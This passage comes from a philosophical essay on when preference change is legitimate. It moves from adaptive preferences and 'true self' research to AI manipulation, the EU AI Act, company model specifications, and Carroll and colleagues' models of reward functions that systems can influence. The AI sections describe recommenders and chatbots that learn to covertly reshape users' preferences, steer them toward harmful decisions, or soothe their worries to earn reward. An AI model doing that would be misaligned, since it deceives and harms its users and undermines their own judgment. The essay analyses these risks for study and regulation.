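- The person doesn't believe all of those facts.
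- The person couldn't believe all of them while they remained the explanation.

The third condition distinguishes covert causes from causes that have merely gone unnoticed. Colburn imagines waking up wanting to climb Ben Nevis because of a photograph he has forgotten seeing. If someone reminded him of the photograph, he could go on wanting to climb the mountain, so the explanation isn't covert.

He contrasts this with a story, which its author later admitted to faking, about a cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. Suppose the flashes had worked, and someone told a customer that they were why she wanted ice cream. She might lose the desire. She might keep it because she has other reasons to like ice cream, in which case the flashes would no longer explain it. Or she might be unable to shake it off and come to see it as an unwelcome craving. In each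 case, her desire would not continue unchanged with the flashes as its full explanation.

We can try the same thing with the manager. She says she doesn't want the top job because it is all office politics, while an observer would say it's because the company doesn't promote women. A friend could show her the promotion records. If she then says she would like the job after all, the barrier had been shaping her preference without her realizing it. If she says she already knew about the barrier and grew to love the work she does now, it probably hadn't.

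This goes beyond the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, because nobody has to hide anything. Colburn objects because we normally trust people's own view of what is important in their lives, and that view loses its authority when something other than their reasons moves them. He thinks this also explains why a preference's history matters, and that Christman's conditions about whether someone would have resisted a change don't explain it.

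In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Donald Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn hasn't shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed through covert influences. He separates what caused a preference from what justifies it, and what started it from what keeps it going. A customer may first buy an ice cream because of a hidden advertisement, then keep buying them because she likes the taste. It would be odd to tell her that ice cream does her no good because of how she discovered it. Colburn could reply that the advertisement no longer explains her preference by then, but this makes the verdict depend more on her present reasons than on the hidden influence.

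In an earlier defence of adaptive preferences (2009), Bruckner proposed that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. He has since added that she should reflect on how the preference formed as well as on what it is for. This makes the standard harder for the manager to meet, because she may be glad to like her quiet job and still be furious when she thinks about why she started to like it.

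A preference can be good for someone even if the way she acquired it was not legitimate. In Breakey's example, Amy's parents hoped to get rich from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. As with Beth and philosophy, it would be a real loss to her if someone now took it away.

### Why adapting is often reasonable

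Everyone's preferences adapt to what is possible. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, a sharp critic of adaptive preferences, agrees that children are better off when they stop wishing they could fly. A person who kept every hopeless wish would be disappointed for much of her life, and would waste time and money she could have spent on something achievable. Breakey adds that wanting something only others can grant gives them power over us, so giving up that wish can make us freer.

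He calls this kind of adjustment Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and distinguishes it from the fox's mistake. The fox formed a belief about how the grapes tasted without any evidence, when he could have just stopped wanting them. Someone rejected by a drama school may reasonably stop wanting to act, but the rejection gives her no reason to think that acting is worthless.

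Adaptation can also rest on a mistake about what is possible. Breakey cites a remark by the Stoic Epictetus about girls who see that men value them only for pleasure, and so put all their hopes in their appearance. They have adapted to what seemed their only chance of happiness, but they may have had other chances that nobody told them about. Similarly, a woman who gave up on university because her school wrongly told her there were no grants has adapted to a barrier that didn't exist. It therefore helps to check whether an option that seemed closed really was, and for how long.

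Where the barrier is real and unjust, Breakey's most useful suggestion is to limit what an adaptive preference can justify. If the manager turns down a promotion, her preference is a good reason for other people to respect her choice, but it doesn't justify the board in keeping the post closed to other women, because it was a sensible response to her own situation and they may not share it. She would make the fox's mistake if she concluded that running a company is wrong for all women, including her daughter.

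This division of labour also helps with a case that passes Colburn's test. Suppose the manager always knew that the company was blocking her because of her sex, and knowingly lowered her ambitions. The explanation for her preference isn't covert, so the preference is authentic by Colburn's test. He accepts that such cases can still be troubling when an injustice has limited someone's options, but he treats that as a separate worry. Dale Dorsey goes further and says that the adaptation is a distraction, because some other consideration always explains what is troubling. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, resists that conclusion, though he agrees that philosophers are far from a consensus on what makes these preferences problematic. If Dorsey is right, a judge has to look directly at what the person has ended up with.

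### Preferences that conflict with basic flourishing

Amartya Sen's best-known evidence that contentment can mislead comes from a 1944 health survey in Calcutta. Karavolas (2017), in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, reports that nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill, and none called their health indifferent, although widows were among the worst-off people in society and often lacked basic nutrition. Medical care distributed according to these complaints would have gone to the men.

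Nussbaum concludes more generally in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes to judge by a list of central capabilities, things a person must be able to do or be to live a decent life. They include being healthy, being safe from violence, using one's mind and having some control over one's surroundings. By this standard, a change is suspect if it leaves someone content to go without one of these things.

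Nussbaum's cases come from India. Vasanti stayed in an abusive marriage for years, apparently thinking that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavy work at a brick kiln for less than the men earned, with no chance of promotion, and accepted this. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme led them to demand water, electricity and a health visitor.

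It isn't obvious that any of these women had adapted their preferences. Breakey thinks Vasanti hated being beaten but had learned that nothing she did would help, or that her unhappiness didn't count. He calls this resignation, and other critics of Nussbaum have drawn the same conclusion. Karavolas makes a similar point about the Calcutta widows, who were mistaken about how ill they were and didn't prefer illness to health. The women in the desert may have wanted clean water without knowing they could get it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of the concept she relies on.

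The distinction affects what would help. A woman who wants to leave her husband but has nowhere to go needs a refuge and an income. One who thinks her suffering doesn't matter may need people who treat it as though it does. The difficult question of whether anyone should try to change what a woman wants arises only if she has truly come to prefer her situation. Before concluding that someone's preferences are at fault, it is worth asking what she would choose if leaving were safe and affordable.

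Serene Khader gives a more exact definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably change it after thinking it over under better conditions. Her definition therefore tests the result of the change, but also how the preference formed and whether it would survive reflection under better conditions.

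The combination excludes cases that a simple result test would catch. Consider four people who eat less than they need:

| Who is going hungry | Conflicts with basic flourishing | Formed in bad conditions | Would probably change in better ones | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mother who thinks women deserve less food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mother who gives her children the only food there is | Yes | Yes | The hunger would end, but not her wish to put them first | Not her priorities |
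| A well-fed campaigner on hunger strike | Yes | No | No | No |
| A monk who fasts on certain days | Probably not | No | No | No |

The second mother shows why a judge has to find out what a person would be giving up. She understands her own worth but had to choose between two bad options, and she needs more food, not different values. A woman who stays with a violent husband may likewise have worked out that leaving would cost her the children. *Adaptive Preferences*, an empirical investigation of feminist theories, describes a disagreement among philosophers. Some think that women who accept abuse are irrational or lack autonomy, while others think that accepting it can be a sound response to the alternatives. In the paper's survey of lay opinion, people often attributed adaptive attitudes to a woman who endures domestic violence.

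Khader's definition doesn't cover the passed-over manager, because a quiet, well-paid job is compatible with basic flourishing. That seems the right judgment about her preference. The injustice is in the company's promotions, and the board should fix it whether or not she wants a promotion.

### The charge of paternalism

When a development worker from a rich country decides that a poor woman's preferences are defective, the worker may override them for the woman's own good. She may also insult the woman by implying that the woman can't think for herself. And the worker's idea of a good life may just be the one she grew up with.

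This is especially hard to judge with disability. Many non-disabled people assume that disability makes a life worse, and many disabled people say that it doesn't. *Disability, rationality, and justice* describes two mistakes. Routinely distrusting what members of a marginalised group say about their own lives is itself an injustice. But people do get used to mistreatment, and if we always take them at their word we may never notice it. A man who uses a wheelchair may be right that he is happy with his body and also be too used to buildings without ramps to complain about them. It would wrong him to dismiss his happiness with his body as adaptation, but if we also take his lack of complaint at face value, we will leave the buildings without ramps.

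Khader replies that calling a preference inappropriately adaptive gives others a reason to look more closely, talk with the person and offer her something better, but doesn't entitle them to override the preference. The person helps decide whether the suspicion was right and what should change. Khader also denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy in general. A woman may undervalue her health and still be an excellent judge of farming, money and her neighbours. Khader wants the conception of flourishing to be minimal and vague enough for people from different cultures to accept, so that it covers being adequately fed but doesn't prescribe a career.

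This is a good answer to the charge of coercion. A clinic that opens in the village and lets women decide whether to come doesn't override anyone's choice. It answers the charge of imposing values less completely, because someone has to write the list, and even a short one can be controversial. For example, a hermit does without most human company, and a devout patient may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. Khader can say that such people probably wouldn't change their minds under better conditions, so their preferences aren't suspect, but the reliability of that prediction depends on the judge's evidence.

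The prediction also has a weakness, because better conditions usually come with other influences. A charity that brings food may also bring staff who praise women for speaking up and give small loans to those who attend meetings. If the women's preferences then change, they may have recovered their self-respect, or they may have adapted to what the charity rewards. A judge would learn more from what the women want two years after the staff have left.

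If a woman has been well fed for several years, has met women who live differently and still gives the best food to her husband, Khader's account offers little reason to keep doubting her preference. An outsider's opinion that she is worse off would be a judgment about the result alone and wouldn't show that her preference is any less her own.

### The judge's idea of a true self

People who assess a change often ask what somebody is like "deep down". Sripada's participants, for example, were more willing to say that a murderer acted freely if they thought the murder expressed his deeper self. Colburn thinks this idea can't help them. If the true self consists of the preferences that are really ours, we still need a way to pick them out. If it exists before any of our preferences, nobody has explained what it is or how we could find it. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*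 similarly criticises economists who study irrational choices for treating each person as though a rational true self lay beneath the biases, without describing how that self would reason.

Psychologists have found that people tend to see whatever they consider good as part of someone's true self. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people about characters whose behaviour had changed. Participants were more likely to say that the new behaviour reflected the character's true self when they thought the behaviour was morally good than when they thought it was bad. So people tend to think that a neglectful father who becomes devoted is showing his real self, but that something has led a devoted father who becomes neglectful away from his.

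A second experiment found that participants' answers also depended on their own moral values. Liberals and conservatives looking at the same change disagreed about whether it had revealed the person's true self, which suggests that the first result doesn't just reflect a belief that humans are good at heart.

In a third experiment, participants read about Mark, whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In one version, he is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In another, he believes that homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. The participants' own values helped to determine which side they took to be the real Mark, and they did not consistently identify his true self with either his feelings or his beliefs.

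The same tendency affects other judgments that look purely factual. In five experiments published in 2015, Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe found that it helped explain why people's moral views influence their judgments about whether someone is happy, what he values and whether he has shown weakness of will. Kevin Tobia reported a related result the same year, using the case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 and supposedly became a different man. People were more likely to say that Gage was no longer the same person in a version of the story where he became cruel than in one where he became kind.

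In 2018, De Freitas and colleagues found the belief in a good true self even among Americans with a low opinion of humanity. They also found it in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to define themselves more by their relationships, and the effect was about as large there as in the United States. Newman and Knobe co-wrote the study, so it broadly extends their earlier work but is not an independent check on it. All of these studies used short stories about strangers, and people may judge someone they know better, such as a brother or a patient, differently.

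The findings don't show that the judgments are always wrong. A man who stops mistreating his children may well be responding to reasons he had half recognised for years. If so, it makes sense to say that he has become more himself. But a judge can't treat the feeling that someone has "found himself" as independent evidence that a change was legitimate, because that feeling may come from the judge's own approval of the change.

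The same bias can affect most of the other tests. A judge has to imagine whether Finley would have objected to the music service's methods, or would still love jazz with full information. A judge who loves jazz will easily imagine Finley shrugging at the news that the service makes money from long sessions, while one who thinks Finley has wasted a year will just as easily imagine Finley being annoyed.

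### The reversal check

A judge can look for this bias by imagining that the same method had produced the opposite preference, and asking whether the method would still have been acceptable. For a school that punishes doubt, the judge can imagine that it taught a different doctrine, but the same test works for almost any influence.

| What happened | The reverse | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
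| An atheist lends a religious friend books and argues with her for a year, and stays her friend whatever she concludes | A religious woman does the same for an atheist friend | Acceptable both ways |
| Parents have their adult daughter seized and held until she renounces a new religion | The group holds her until she renounces her parents' religion | Unacceptable both ways |
| Friends make a woman feel guilty so that she won't return to a violent partner | Friends make her feel guilty so that she will return to him | Much worse in one direction |

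In the first two rows, the judge's opinion of religion should make no difference. A judge who approves of the kidnapping but is horrified by the reverse is judging the daughter's new beliefs rather than what her parents did to her.

The third row is different, because the partner's violence gives most people a good reason to treat the two directions differently. The friends may still have been right to use guilt, but the check shows that their justification is the danger, so they should be ready to give evidence of it and to explain why honest persuasion wouldn't have been enough. They can't defend themselves by saying that guilt is a fair method, since they would condemn it in the opposite case.

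The method has to stay the same when the judge reverses the result, so it must be described carefully. Suppose a doctor persuades a patient to stop smoking by showing him accurate figures on lung cancer. Persuading him to start would take false figures, which would be a different method. The fair description is that the doctor shows patients the full evidence, whichever choice it supports. If the evidence had favoured smoking, the same method would have led the patient to smoke, and it would still have been honest. A doctor who shows only the figures that support her advice would fail this version of the check, even if she happens to be right.

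An organisation that reviews many cases could run the check on its own staff. Half would read an account in which a student leaves a church after certain pressure from her friends, and the other half an account in which she joins one after the same pressure. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second call the change legitimate, the direction of the change accounts for the 30-point gap. The organisation would then have to find a reason for the difference or admit that its reviewers had none. A single judge can't run this test on herself, because reading one version would affect how she reads the other. She can, however, write down her verdict on the method of influence before she learns which way the person changed, or ask a colleague with opposite sympathies to read the same file.

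The check also applies when someone's preferences adapt to their circumstances without a manipulator. Suppose a man who liked his quiet job joins a company that promotes men like him quickly. Everyone around him is after the top post, and within a few years he wants it too. His preference adapted to his options as much as the passed-over manager's did, and he may be just as unaware of the cause. Yet few people would ask whether his ambition is really his own. Someone who questions only the manager's contentment should have a reason, such as the unfairness of the barrier she faced. But that unfairness counts against the company, not against what she now wants.

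## When the influence comes from a machine that may have no intentions

Perhaps nobody intended to make Finley love jazz, just as nobody intended to make the passed-over manager want a quieter job. The engineers who built Finley's feed may never have thought about music. They trained software to keep people watching, and jazz turned out to keep Finley watching. If manipulation requires someone who intends it, it is hard to say who manipulated Finley.

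Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two requirements about intention. The general requirement is that only something capable of forming intentions can manipulate. The specific requirement is that the manipulator must also intend something in particular, such as giving the victim an inappropriate emotion. They illustrate the general idea with Marcia Baron's example of an odd apology, in which someone is sorry for manipulating a friend but had no idea they were doing so.

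Philosophers have found reasons to relax the requirement that a manipulator intend to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and this seems manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it. But Joan at least wants something from her relatives. An algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps whichever sells the most has no wants in the ordinary sense, yet it may select a message that we would call manipulative if a salesman had written it.

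A chatbot's designer may intend the result without having chosen the method. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites research in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even though nobody had told the agents which tactics to use. The user sees only the reply. A reply may be warm and confident because the company planned it, because the model imitated human writing, or because the people who rated its answers during training liked warmth.

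One response is to look for the intention elsewhere. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking to the designer, the product's purpose, the user, or, as in negligence law, the foreseeable effects. In Finley's case, the designer wanted longer sessions, while Finley wanted something to watch. Foreseeable effects are the easiest to establish because they don't depend on anyone's state of mind. However, a librarian can also foresee that a jazz shelf will create some jazz lovers, so foreseeability alone can't make a change in preferences illegitimate.

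### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include. They don't settle on a definition, but someone judging a preference change can check for each feature.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise the score it receives in training. To check for one, researchers can draw a causal influence diagram, which shows what the system decides, what those decisions affect and what determines the score. In Finley's case, one arrow would run from tonight's videos to Finley's taste, and another from Finley's taste to the minutes Finley watches next week. The system can raise its score by changing Finley's taste if next week's minutes count towards the score, but not if only tonight's minutes count.

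The diagram can mislead if the engineers draw the wrong arrows, and it is often unclear where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin. A company that scores its system only on tonight's minutes may also adjust it every month and keep whichever version earns the most, which brings back the long-term pressure. A language model may have picked up manipulative habits from novels and web pages, so examining its objective alone won't reveal them. And a system may have an incentive without acting on it, for example because it had too little training to learn how.

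Carroll and colleagues include *intent* to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. By their definition, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that it has a mind, and they insist that designers remain responsible. Hal Ashton's definition requires that the system could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

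Finley's feed meets Ashton's conditions for intending a longer session. It could have shown folk music instead of jazz, it records how long Finley watches, it predicts that jazz will lengthen the session, and longer sessions raise its score. But it may not intend Finley to love jazz. If the software keeps no estimate of Finley's tastes, it can't observe that result, and the love of jazz is a side effect. If it keeps an estimate and uses it to plan future sessions, it may intend both the longer session and the love of jazz.

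Engineers could investigate this by retraining the system on simulated users who watch less once they love jazz. A system that plans around its users' tastes would learn to avoid turning them into jazz lovers, while one that optimizes only for tonight's session would keep recommending jazz as long as it held their attention. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment, because the company owns the system and has little reason to help anyone show that it manipulates people. Even insiders may struggle to work out what a large model predicts, and researchers haven't agreed on how much planning amounts to intent. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad, because it would include a system that once showed someone a harmful video while trying options at random.

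*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable way to measure it, because users can be wrong about how a system works, and people tend to say yes when an interviewer suggests that something influenced them. The designers may not know how the system works either. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of. Finley knows that software picks the videos, but may not know that it picks them to fill time, or that jazz works particularly well on Finley.

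Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, an influence that someone knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. These categories leave out a companion chatbot that begs its user not to log off. The user can see what is happening, resent it and stay for another hour, but "coerced" seems too strong a word.

To establish *harm*, a judge has to decide whether the person would have been better off without the influence. Without this recommender, Finley might have had a random feed, a list of the newest videos, a rival's recommender or no platform at all. If the rival's recommender would have got Finley hooked on gambling streams, Finley was better off with the jazz feed. The judge must also decide which parts of a person a system may change. Software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, for example, is supposed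 to change what the pupil believes.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they want to be influenced, for example how much time they want to spend on a platform next month. Asking them relies less on an outsider's values, but a platform that earns money from long sessions has a reason not to ask, or not to act on the answers.

When judging a particular change, incentive is usually the best feature to start with, because a company's records should show what it trained the system to maximise. There is some indirect evidence that such incentives have had effects. Platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that their recommenders had learned to promote them, though Carroll and colleagues note that users' and publishers' behaviour probably also contributed.

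### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that machines never manipulate anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people will probably dislike both answers. Some philosophers say instead that machines manipulate in a looser sense. A more useful alternative is Klenk's view, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), that manipulation is a kind of negligence. On this view, a manipulator chooses a method because it gets people to think, feel or want something, not because it shows them reasons to.

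Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar tries to get people to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk thinks someone can manipulate people without wanting to mislead them, if he doesn't care whether his influence helps them see their reasons.

This describes an engagement-driven feed very well. Suppose the service has three videos to choose from:

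| Video | Predicted minutes watched | Helps Finley decide whether jazz is worth the time |
|---|---|---|
| Short clips of crowds in tears at concerts | 11 | Hardly at all |
| A saxophonist explains what to listen for in a solo | 6 | A lot |
| Former fans explain why they lost interest | 4 | A lot |

The system compares only the minutes, so it shows the clips. If the saxophonist's video had scored 12, Finley would have seen that instead and learned something, but only by luck. Swapping the entries in the last column would not change the system's choice. Anyone who knows the scoring formula can see this without a theory of machine minds.

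Chatbots are a less clear case. Carroll and colleagues cite a suggestion that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because the people who rate their answers prefer an authoritative tone. A tone selected this way is indifferent to reasons. But if the raters also check facts and mark down errors, the training rewards good reasons to some extent, so indifference is a matter of degree.

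Software can't take care, so calling it negligent may seem odd. One reply is to attribute the negligence to designers who didn't do enough to prevent manipulative effects. Klenk also separates the question of whether someone has been manipulated from what the manipulator is like. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg. Othello's jealousy would be just as manipulated as in the original. If a bad dream had made Othello jealous, his jealousy would be tragic but not manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, his belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it.

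Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. This suits a judge who is assessing a change in Finley rather than the software. But the judge then has to know what counts as an injustice, and therefore what the music service owed Finley.

Under Klenk's idea of negligence, too much can easily count as manipulation. A father sings his baby a lullaby because it works, not because it gives the baby a reason to sleep. People dress up for job interviews to make a good impression, though one outfit is little evidence of how they work. Or suppose two health agencies print the same photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets. One chose it because it shows how bad the disease is, while the other tested fifty photographs and kept the one that made the most smokers quit. By Klenk's account, only the second agency is manipulative, even though smokers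 see the same picture and may learn the same thing from it.

Klenk has a partial answer, because negligence means falling short of a norm, and neither the baby nor the interview case breaks one. Nobody owes a baby reasons, and interviewers expect candidates to dress up. But to use the account, we then need to know when people are owed reasons. Someone who consults a chatbot about an operation is surely owed more than someone who opens a feed for entertainment. The second health agency also seems to have done nothing worse than fail to ask whether its photograph gives people good reasons, which it happens to do. Indifference to reasons is therefore a good ground for investigating a system, but whether it is objectionable depends on what people rely on the system for and how much is at stake.

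### What the European Union prohibits

Lawmakers can't wait for philosophers to agree. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or its effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
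- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or its effect" mean that a regulator needn't prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour. Although "purposefully" seems to require intention, the Act's preamble states that the provider need not intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also state that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody designed, for example from its training data. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and the preamble adds that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself prohibited.

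The legislators chose to test for the technique, its effect on a decision and the harm. They did not test for a system's incentives, which may be the easiest thing to find in a company's records. The harm condition also fits slow influence badly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that small harms can add up, as when someone loses years to mindless scrolling, but no single evening does significant harm.

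In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 for covering behaviour but not preferences. The final article has the same gap. They argue that a system could change what someone wants now but affect what they do only much later, when nobody would connect the two. They also point out that systems that learn people's preferences tend to change them, because what a system learns affects what it shows people next. They propose prohibiting systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

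The delay is partly a problem of evidence. If a feed gives someone a taste for gambling in March and he loses his savings in November, the article could still apply, but someone would have to prove the connection. The gap is more serious when no harmful decision follows. A woman who gradually stops caring about her friends has lost something important, but she may never make a decision that a court could examine.

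But the proposed amendment would be hard to apply. Franklin and colleagues define preferences so broadly that almost every recommendation affects one. To show that a system had distorted a preference, a regulator would need to know what the undistorted one would have been. They also define an informed decision partly as one free of manipulation, but the law identifies manipulation by whether it impairs informed decisions, so the definitions are circular.

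### What two AI companies tell their models

Companies can set stricter rules for their own models than the law does. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. One of the document's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

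*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the new Spec that warn against two opposite mistakes. A model can aim only for immediate approval, which fails people when they most need help, or it can replace their judgment with its own when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have already made. This is close to the test of what someone would want with fuller information, except that the user does the reflecting.

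The Spec OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier also committed the company not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these commitments are unchanged. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to offer evidence, demonstrations and arguments, and to appeal to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Under the constitution, Claude has probably gone wrong if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it is good for them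 and not because they feel compelled to.

Mowshowitz describes the OpenAI document as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. On influence, though, the two documents differ in practice mainly in focus. OpenAI's passages are about who makes the decision, while Anthropic's are about whether the influence would hold up if it were explained.

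### Finley's feed under the three sets of rules

The feed probably doesn't break European law. Finley watched more videos and bought concert tickets they would not otherwise have bought, so the feed affected their decisions. But it would be hard to show that it appreciably impaired Finley's ability to make an informed decision, and harder still to show significant harm, since a few late nights and some tickets wouldn't be enough. The case would be stronger if the service had faked other listeners' enthusiasm and Finley had gone into serious debt to follow a band. Even then, the offence would concern the debt and the decisions that led to it, not the love of jazz itself.

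Neither company's document governs a music service's ranking software. But suppose the service replaces the feed with a chatbot built on one of their models, and tells it to keep listeners watching. Under OpenAI's Spec, businesses can direct how a model works in their products, so the chatbot could openly recommend jazz. If Finley had mentioned an early shift and it was one in the morning, the chatbot should probably point out that another concert film would leave little time for sleep. It shouldn't decide that Finley really wants to sleep and refuse to play the film, or quietly cultivate a taste for jazz to lengthen future sessions.

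Whether Anthropic's warning sign applies depends largely on how Finley would react to hearing that the chatbot suggests jazz to prolong the session. Christman's first condition depends on much the same prediction, and the two are equally hard to apply.

The warning sign also depends on the model being able to tell why it is recommending jazz. Training may have favoured phrases that keep people talking without giving the model any way to report this. If Finley asked, the chatbot might say it suggested jazz because Finley seemed to enjoy it. That could be true and still leave out the main cause. An auditor would be more likely to find that cause by examining what the training rewarded than by questioning the chatbot.

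## Choosing which of a user's changing preferences an AI system should serve

An audit may show that a system's training rewarded the wrong thing, but engineers still have to decide what to reward instead. If they choose the user's preferences, and those preferences change, they must decide which ones count. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Months later she tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, then make it harder by supposing that the assistant caused the change. If its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than urging her to eat well. Alice would be truly satisfied with her burgers, though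 she might have been horrified by the prospect when she first asked for help.

### A model in which the ratings can change

Carroll and colleagues adapt the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a system that acts in steps and tries to collect the highest total score. Normally one fixed reward function scores every step. In their version the reward function can change, and the system's own actions can change it. The model has five parts:

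- the situations the outside world can be in
- the cognitive states the person can be in, which include anything that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- the actions the system can take
- a rule giving the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
- a reward function for each cognitive state, which scores events as someone in that state would score them

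In symbols, the model is ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩. S is the set of situations s, Θ the set of cognitive states θ, and A the set of actions a. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of moving to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a. Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in state θ gives to action a when it leads from s to s′. The same event can have a different score for each θ, and the model doesn't specify which score to use.

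Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos until a system shows him one. At each step the system can show him a video, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original view or returns him to it. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Show a conspiracy video | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's converted view | +100 | −100 |

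Suppose the system shows Bob three videos in turn. He hates the first one, but it converts him, so he likes the other two. If each video is scored by his preferences when he watches it, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. The total would be −300 if all three were scored by his original preferences, and +300 if they were scored by his final ones.

| Whose view counts | Three videos | Doing nothing three times |
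|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | +100 | +30 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | +30 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | +30 |
| Converted Bob's throughout | +300 | −300 |

(Bob's view at the end depends on what the system did. If it did nothing, he never converted.)

Doing nothing is the best plan according to Bob's original view and the worst according to his converted view. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no plan is best according to every view the person could come to have. In such a case, the engineers must choose a view before they can determine which plan is best.

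Different numbers wouldn't remove the difficulty. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first video at −1,000, so that converting him never gives the higher total over three steps. But converted Bob could then score each video at +1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop there. Adding up their scores, like Pettigrew's weighted average of selves, also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale.

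### Eight objectives

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every plan that scores best would make the person's views develop differently than if the system had done nothing. Influence that is only a side effect counts, and a system can have this incentive even if nothing in its training represents the user's views.

They compare eight objectives that engineers might choose. In the table, Bob starts with his original view unless it states otherwise.

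| Objective | Which view scores each step | What happens to Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at that moment | The system converts him | It pays to change people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | The view they have at the end | The system converts him, even if it has only one step | Any change counts as a success if the person ends up approving |
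| Initial reward | The view they had at the start | The system leaves him alone, but if he starts out converted it keeps him that way | It freezes old preferences, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The views they would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still push them off it |
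| Constrained real-time reward | The view at that moment, but the system may not alter how views develop | The system leaves him alone | It rules out welcome influence, and often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The present view, looking one step ahead | The system leaves him alone, but keeps a converted Bob converted | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers pick | It depends which view they pick | Someone has to know the right view, and the system can still push people away from it |
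| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to have | The system leaves him alone | Often the only plan it allows is to do nothing |

Real-time reward can recommend a change that the person opposes both before and after it, even though it seems reasonable to have each moment rated by the person living through it. Suppose a man scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. The influence would make him score more generously, giving 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Judged by his preferences either before or after the influence, the system should leave him alone. But over three steps, leaving him alone totals 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

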